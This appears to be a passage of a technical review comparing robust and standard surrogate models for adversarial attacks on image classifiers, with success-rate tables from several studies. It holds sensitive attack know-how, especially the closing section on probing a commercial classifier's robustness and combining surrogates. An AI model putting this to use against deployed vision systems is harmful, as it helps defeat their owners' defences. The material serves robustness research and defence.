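Cheng, Miao and colleagues used robust surrogates to guide query-based attacks on three robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. The targets came from Rice and colleagues (2020), the TRADES paper, and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). The TRADES model was the surrogate for the other two, and the Rice model was the surrogate for TRADES. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the median number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

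| Robust target | RGF, no surrogate | P-RGF | Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | P-BO, weight 1 | P-BO, fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 9.3 (215) | 23.4 (33) | 26.1 (129) | 36.2 (11) | 36.2 (11) |
| TRADES | 9.2 (212) | 22.8 (31) | 23.7 (288) | 32.2 (11) | 33.9 (11) |
| Rebuffi | 8.4 (221) | 19.1 (31) | 20.4 (112) | 25.9 (11) | 27.2 (11) |

The robust surrogate more than doubled the success rate of RGF and raised that of Bayesian optimisation by a third or more. Successful attacks also needed far fewer queries. In the experiments on standard ImageNet models, a low median query count often hid many failures, but here the surrogate lowered both the median and the failure rate.

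P-BO starts with ten random images, so a median of 11 queries means that at least half of its successes came by the first image it chose with the surrogate's help. On the Rice model, half of its successes is about 18% of all the attacked images, nearly twice as many as RGF succeeded on with up to 1,000 queries. P-BO has learned little from the target by then, so these early successes are close to those of a pure transfer attack.

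When P-RGF succeeded, it also usually did so early. Its successes on the Rice model took 38 queries on average, so at most 8% of them came after the 500th query. With the same surrogate, P-BO broke at least another 12.8% of the images, so some of the images P-RGF failed on were breakable. Even Bayesian optimisation with no surrogate did slightly better than P-RGF on all three targets. A well-aligned surrogate therefore doesn't make up for a search method that stops making progress.

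A fixed weight of 1 did little harm here, although it had cut success rates sharply on ImageNet. In the linear example used to explain P-BO's regret bound, a weight of 1 tightens the bound only when the alignment is above 0.5. The highest cosine that Wang, Chang and colleagues measured between robust CIFAR-10 models was 0.49. At that alignment, a weight of 1 makes the bound only about 1% looser than using no surrogate, while the best weight makes it 13% tighter.

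Cheng, Miao and colleagues ran no standard surrogate against these targets, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the surrogate being robust. The near-zero cosines between the gradients of standard surrogates and those of a robust target suggest that nearly all of it does.

### Swapping the surrogate on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues made the missing comparison on ImageNet by running the same attacks, mostly transfer attacks, with standard and robust surrogates at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For attacks that need one surrogate, they used a WideResNet-101-2 with either standard or adversarial training, so the architecture stayed the same. GHOST, one such attack, makes many variants of this network by randomly rescaling its skip connections.

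BASES and TREMBA, which also query the target, use several surrogates. The standard version of BASES used ten and that of TREMBA four, while the robust version of each used two, the robust WideResNet and a robust Swin-B. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with standard surrogates and then with robust ones. The last column gives the success rate of AutoAttack, the white-box attack used for comparison.

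| Target | MI-FGSM | GHOST | BASES | TREMBA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.6 → 16.0 | 49.4 → 18.0 | 81.1 → 17.9 | 89.6 → 67.5 | – |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.0 → 12.4 | 1.1 → 14.2 | 2.4 → 12.0 | 4.1 → 10.6 | 50.5 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6 → 9.7 | 0.5 → 9.2 | 1.2 → 12.0 | 1.5 → 4.9 | 26.0 |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5 → 8.9 | 0.5 → 8.2 | 1.3 → 12.6 | 1.3 → 4.4 | 26.0 |

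Swapping in robust surrogates raised success rates against the robust targets by 6.42 percentage points on average across all the attacks in the study. This gain is more significant than it sounds because AutoAttack itself breaks only 26% of images on the two strongest targets. On Swin-L, GHOST rose from about 2% of AutoAttack's success rate to 31%, and BASES from 5% to 48%.

Architecture seems to matter much less between these robust models than between standard ones. With a robust convolutional surrogate, MI-FGSM and GHOST did almost as well against the transformer Swin-L as against the convolutional ConvNeXt-L. These two targets are equally robust to AutoAttack. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' attacks from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded about twice as often against Inception-v3 as against ViT-B/16.

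The result for BASES needs more caution, because the same team trained its Swin-B surrogate and the Swin-L target. The shared architecture could have inflated the success rate, but BASES did nearly as well on ConvNeXt-L, which that team also trained. On ResNet-18, which a different team trained, BASES reached only 24% of AutoAttack's success rate, compared with 46% on ConvNeXt-L and 48% on Swin-L. GHOST, which did not use Swin-B, varied much less, from 28% to 36%. Similar training may therefore have helped BASES more than a similar architecture did. But ResNet-18 is also much smaller and less robust, which could explain part of the difference.

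Switching from standard to robust surrogates also moved BASES from far behind Square to ahead of it on the strongest targets. Square uses no surrogate and fooled Swin-L on 8.65% of images with up to 1,000 queries, while BASES adjusts the weights of its surrogates for only 20 rounds. Square still did better than BASES on the robust ResNet-18, with a success rate of 20.6%.

Djilani and colleagues are less impressed by the improvement. Even the best attack with a robust surrogate reached a success rate of only about 12.5% on Swin-L, and they doubt that adding a robust surrogate is a suitable way to adapt an attack. They are right that the odds remain poor for an attacker who needs to fool the target on one particular photograph. But the target itself is mostly what limits the success rate, and a surrogate that brings an attack to nearly half of AutoAttack's success rate provides useful information.

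### A robust surrogate can lose its robustness

One attack, LGV, performed about as well with the robust WideResNet as with the standard one. Switching to the robust surrogate raised its success rate against Swin-L only from 1.10% to 1.57%, and its success rate against the standard ResNet-50 fell only from 87.39% to 81.34%.

Djilani and colleagues traced this to LGV's extra training, which had removed the surrogate's robustness. They used AutoAttack to test ten of the copies that LGV saves during that training, and none labelled any image correctly under attack. Ten GHOST variants of the same robust network kept an average accuracy of 51.54%.

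This accident strengthens the case that robustness itself makes the difference. LGV and GHOST started from the same robust network. When LGV removed its robustness, the network became a good surrogate for the standard target and a poor one for robust targets. LGV and GHOST differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't perfect, but differences in architecture or original training data can't easily explain the result.

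Djilani and colleagues recommend retesting a surrogate's robustness after any preliminary training. The same advice probably applies to other methods that fine-tune the surrogate, such as the model alignment of Ma and colleagues. Fine-tuning a robust surrogate on ordinary images may gradually turn it into a standard one.

### Robust surrogates against standard targets

A robust surrogate is usually a poor choice against a standard target. In the P-BO experiments on CIFAR-10, Cheng, Miao and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with several surrogates, using a fitted weight each time:

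| Surrogate | Training | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | standard | 15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | standard | 19 |
| VGG-16 | standard | 20 |
| TRADES model | robust | 66 |
| None | – | 83 |

All of these attacks succeeded on at least 99.6% of images, so failures hardly affect the comparison. Replacing the WideResNet with a different standard architecture added at most 5 queries, while replacing it with a robust model added 51. On these small images, a mismatch in training added far more queries than a mismatch in architecture.

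The loss was larger on ImageNet. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates lowered the success rate on the standard ResNet-50 by 35.19 percentage points on average. TREMBA lost much less than BASES did, probably because BASES can only change how much weight it gives each surrogate, which won't help much if none of them has a useful gradient. TREMBA uses its queries to search among the patterns of an image generator, so it has more ways to recover from a bad starting point.

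Still, robust surrogates do better against standard targets than standard surrogates do against robust ones. MI-FGSM fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 16.0% of images with the robust WideResNet as the surrogate, but fooled the robust ResNet-18 on only 1.0% with the standard WideResNet. The robust target is harder to fool, but that explains only a factor of about two in this sixteenfold difference, because AutoAttack fools it on half the images.

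Jones and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between the representations of robust and standard networks, though they describe the two as highly entangled. One interpretation is that standard models use many of the same features as robust models, plus many that robust models ignore. An attack on a robust surrogate would then have to change features that the target also uses, while an attack on a standard surrogate could succeed by changing only features that a robust target ignores.

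The cosine similarity between a robust and a standard model's gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but standard models have larger gradients, so the same weak alignment raises their loss more. This difference can grow over many steps because a robust surrogate's loss is smoother, which keeps its gradient reliable over a longer distance.

### Why slight robustness can help

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied an apparent exception. A surrogate made slightly robust by training on very small perturbations can produce images that fool standard targets more often than a standard surrogate's images do. A strongly robust surrogate does not have this advantage.

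They attribute this to a trade-off between two effects of adversarial training. It makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but makes its gradient less similar to those of standard targets, which hurts transfer. Because the curvature levels off at small training budgets while the similarity keeps falling, a small budget provides most of the smoothness with little drop in similarity, and a larger one mainly lowers the similarity further.

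To see how this can produce a peak, suppose the success of a transfer attack depends on the surrogate's alignment multiplied by the share of the attack's progress on the surrogate that carries over to the target.

| Surrogate | Alignment | Share that carries over | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.030 | 40% | 0.012 |
| Slightly robust | 0.027 | 80% | 0.022 |
| Strongly robust | 0.010 | 90% | 0.009 |

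The slightly robust surrogate has neither the best alignment nor the smoothest loss, but it has the highest product.

The balance is probably different in a query-based attack, which checks the target's scores at every step, so it depends less on the smoothness of the surrogate's loss. If the share that carries over were close to 100% for all three surrogates in the example, the standard one would be best. The attacker can also smooth a standard surrogate without adversarial training, by averaging its gradient over slightly altered copies of the image. The query-based experiments above used strongly robust surrogates, so they don't test whether slight robustness would help.

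*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which studies targeted attacks, also argues for slightly robust surrogates. Djilani and colleagues note that the surrogates it treats as robust are ResNet-50s with basic adversarial training, which later tests found only slightly robust. They also argue that slight robustness is no longer appealing, because very large models with heavy data augmentation can now become strongly robust without losing accuracy on clean images. That is a good argument for someone defending a model, but an attacker facing a standard target has a different reason to prefer a slightly robust surrogate. Strong adversarial training would make the surrogate's gradient less like the target's, however accurate the surrogate was.

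### Recent studies that seem to disagree

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, reports that robust surrogates work better than standard ones against both standard and robust targets, which appears to contradict the results of Djilani and colleagues. The study used four surrogate architectures and eight larger target architectures on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 adversarial images, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

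| Surrogates | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The numbers within each column can be compared directly because the targets are the same. Against robust targets, robust surrogates were much better, as in the other experiments. Against standard targets, they were about 6 percentage points better, whereas Djilani and colleagues found them 35 points worse on average.

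The two columns aren't directly comparable, because adversarial training had lowered the robust targets' accuracy on clean images. The larger robust models labelled only about 59% to 69% of them correctly. If the average was about 65%, the robust surrogates fooled the robust targets on roughly 80% of the images those targets would otherwise have labelled correctly. Standard surrogates fooled standard targets on at most about 67% of such images, even if those targets made no mistakes on clean images. The study's most striking claim, that attacks transfer better between robust models than between standard ones, therefore still holds after this correction.

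The choice of norm and the attacker's goal don't explain the disagreement with Djilani and colleagues, because both studies used untargeted attacks under the ℓ∞ norm. They differ in two other important ways:

- **Attack budget.** *Defense That Attacks* allowed changes of 16/255, four times the budget of Djilani and colleagues. At this size, an attack can visibly alter the shapes and edges that robust models rely on, and standard models probably use some of those features too.
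- **Degree of robustness.** The models in *Defense That Attacks* trained on perturbations of only 2/255. When PGD attacked them directly at 4/255, the four robust surrogates kept accuracies of 7% to 14%. The GHOST variants that Djilani and colleagues tested kept about 52% at the same budget, against the stronger AutoAttack.

By this standard, the robust surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* are only slightly robust. The trade-off between smoothness and similarity would predict their small advantage against standard targets, but the larger budget could also produce it. The two studies differ in both surrogate robustness and budget, so comparing them can't show which factor matters more. Testing slightly and strongly robust surrogates at both budgets would separate the two effects.

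The targets' weak robustness also helps explain why attacks between robust models did much better than those on Swin-L. A white-box PGD attack at 4/255 already reduces the accuracy of every robust model in the study to 19% or less. The transferred images reduced it to 13% on average, but with a budget of 16/255, eight times as large as the changes the targets were trained to resist. A budget that large can make a surrogate look very effective.

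*Defense That Attacks* warns of an "ecosystem" risk, in which each published robust model gives attackers a better surrogate for the others. The evidence is consistent with this warning, but the risk is much smaller at smaller budgets. The same change of surrogate lowered accuracy by 35 points in that paper and raised success rates by 6 points in the experiments of Djilani and colleagues.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) provides a check at the smaller budget. PGD images from a robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard version only 5.6% of the time, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 61.5% between two standard copies. This agrees with Djilani and colleagues' results, and would be expected if either the small budget or the stronger adversarial training removes the advantage against standard targets.

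A November 2025 study of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models found that the surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor in how well attacks transferred. This need not conflict with the other results. If nearly all the surrogates were robust, the study compared only degrees of robustness and missed the large difference between standard and robust training. Pooling different kinds of target could also hide an effect, because a robust surrogate helps against some targets and hurts against others.

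### When the target's training is unknown

An attacker often doesn't know whether a commercial classifier is robust. Djilani and colleagues suggest choosing the surrogate according to how robust the target appears to be. A query-based attack can test this directly by measuring the slope of the target's loss along the gradients of a standard and a robust surrogate.

For the robust CIFAR-10 target XCiT-L12, Wang, Chang and colleagues reported a gradient cosine of 0.012 with a standard WideResNet and 0.49 with a robust ResNet. The slope along the robust surrogate's gradient would therefore be about 40 times as steep as along the standard one's. Even with noisy scores, one query along each gradient should usually be enough to tell which surrogate to follow.

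The attacker can also use a standard and a robust surrogate together. Their gradients are nearly perpendicular, so each contributes information that the other lacks. In the projection method of Cheng, Wu and Zhu, adding a second surrogate improves the quality of the gradient estimate by the squared cosine between that surrogate's gradient and the target's, and requires about one more query per step.

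Some targets are vulnerable to attacks from both standard and robust surrogates. Standard surrogates worked better on the RobustBench model that combines a robust network with a standard one than on Swin-L. With the robust surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.6% of images against the combined model, nearly as many as the 8.9% against Swin-L. An attack on such a target might therefore do best with both kinds of surrogate.
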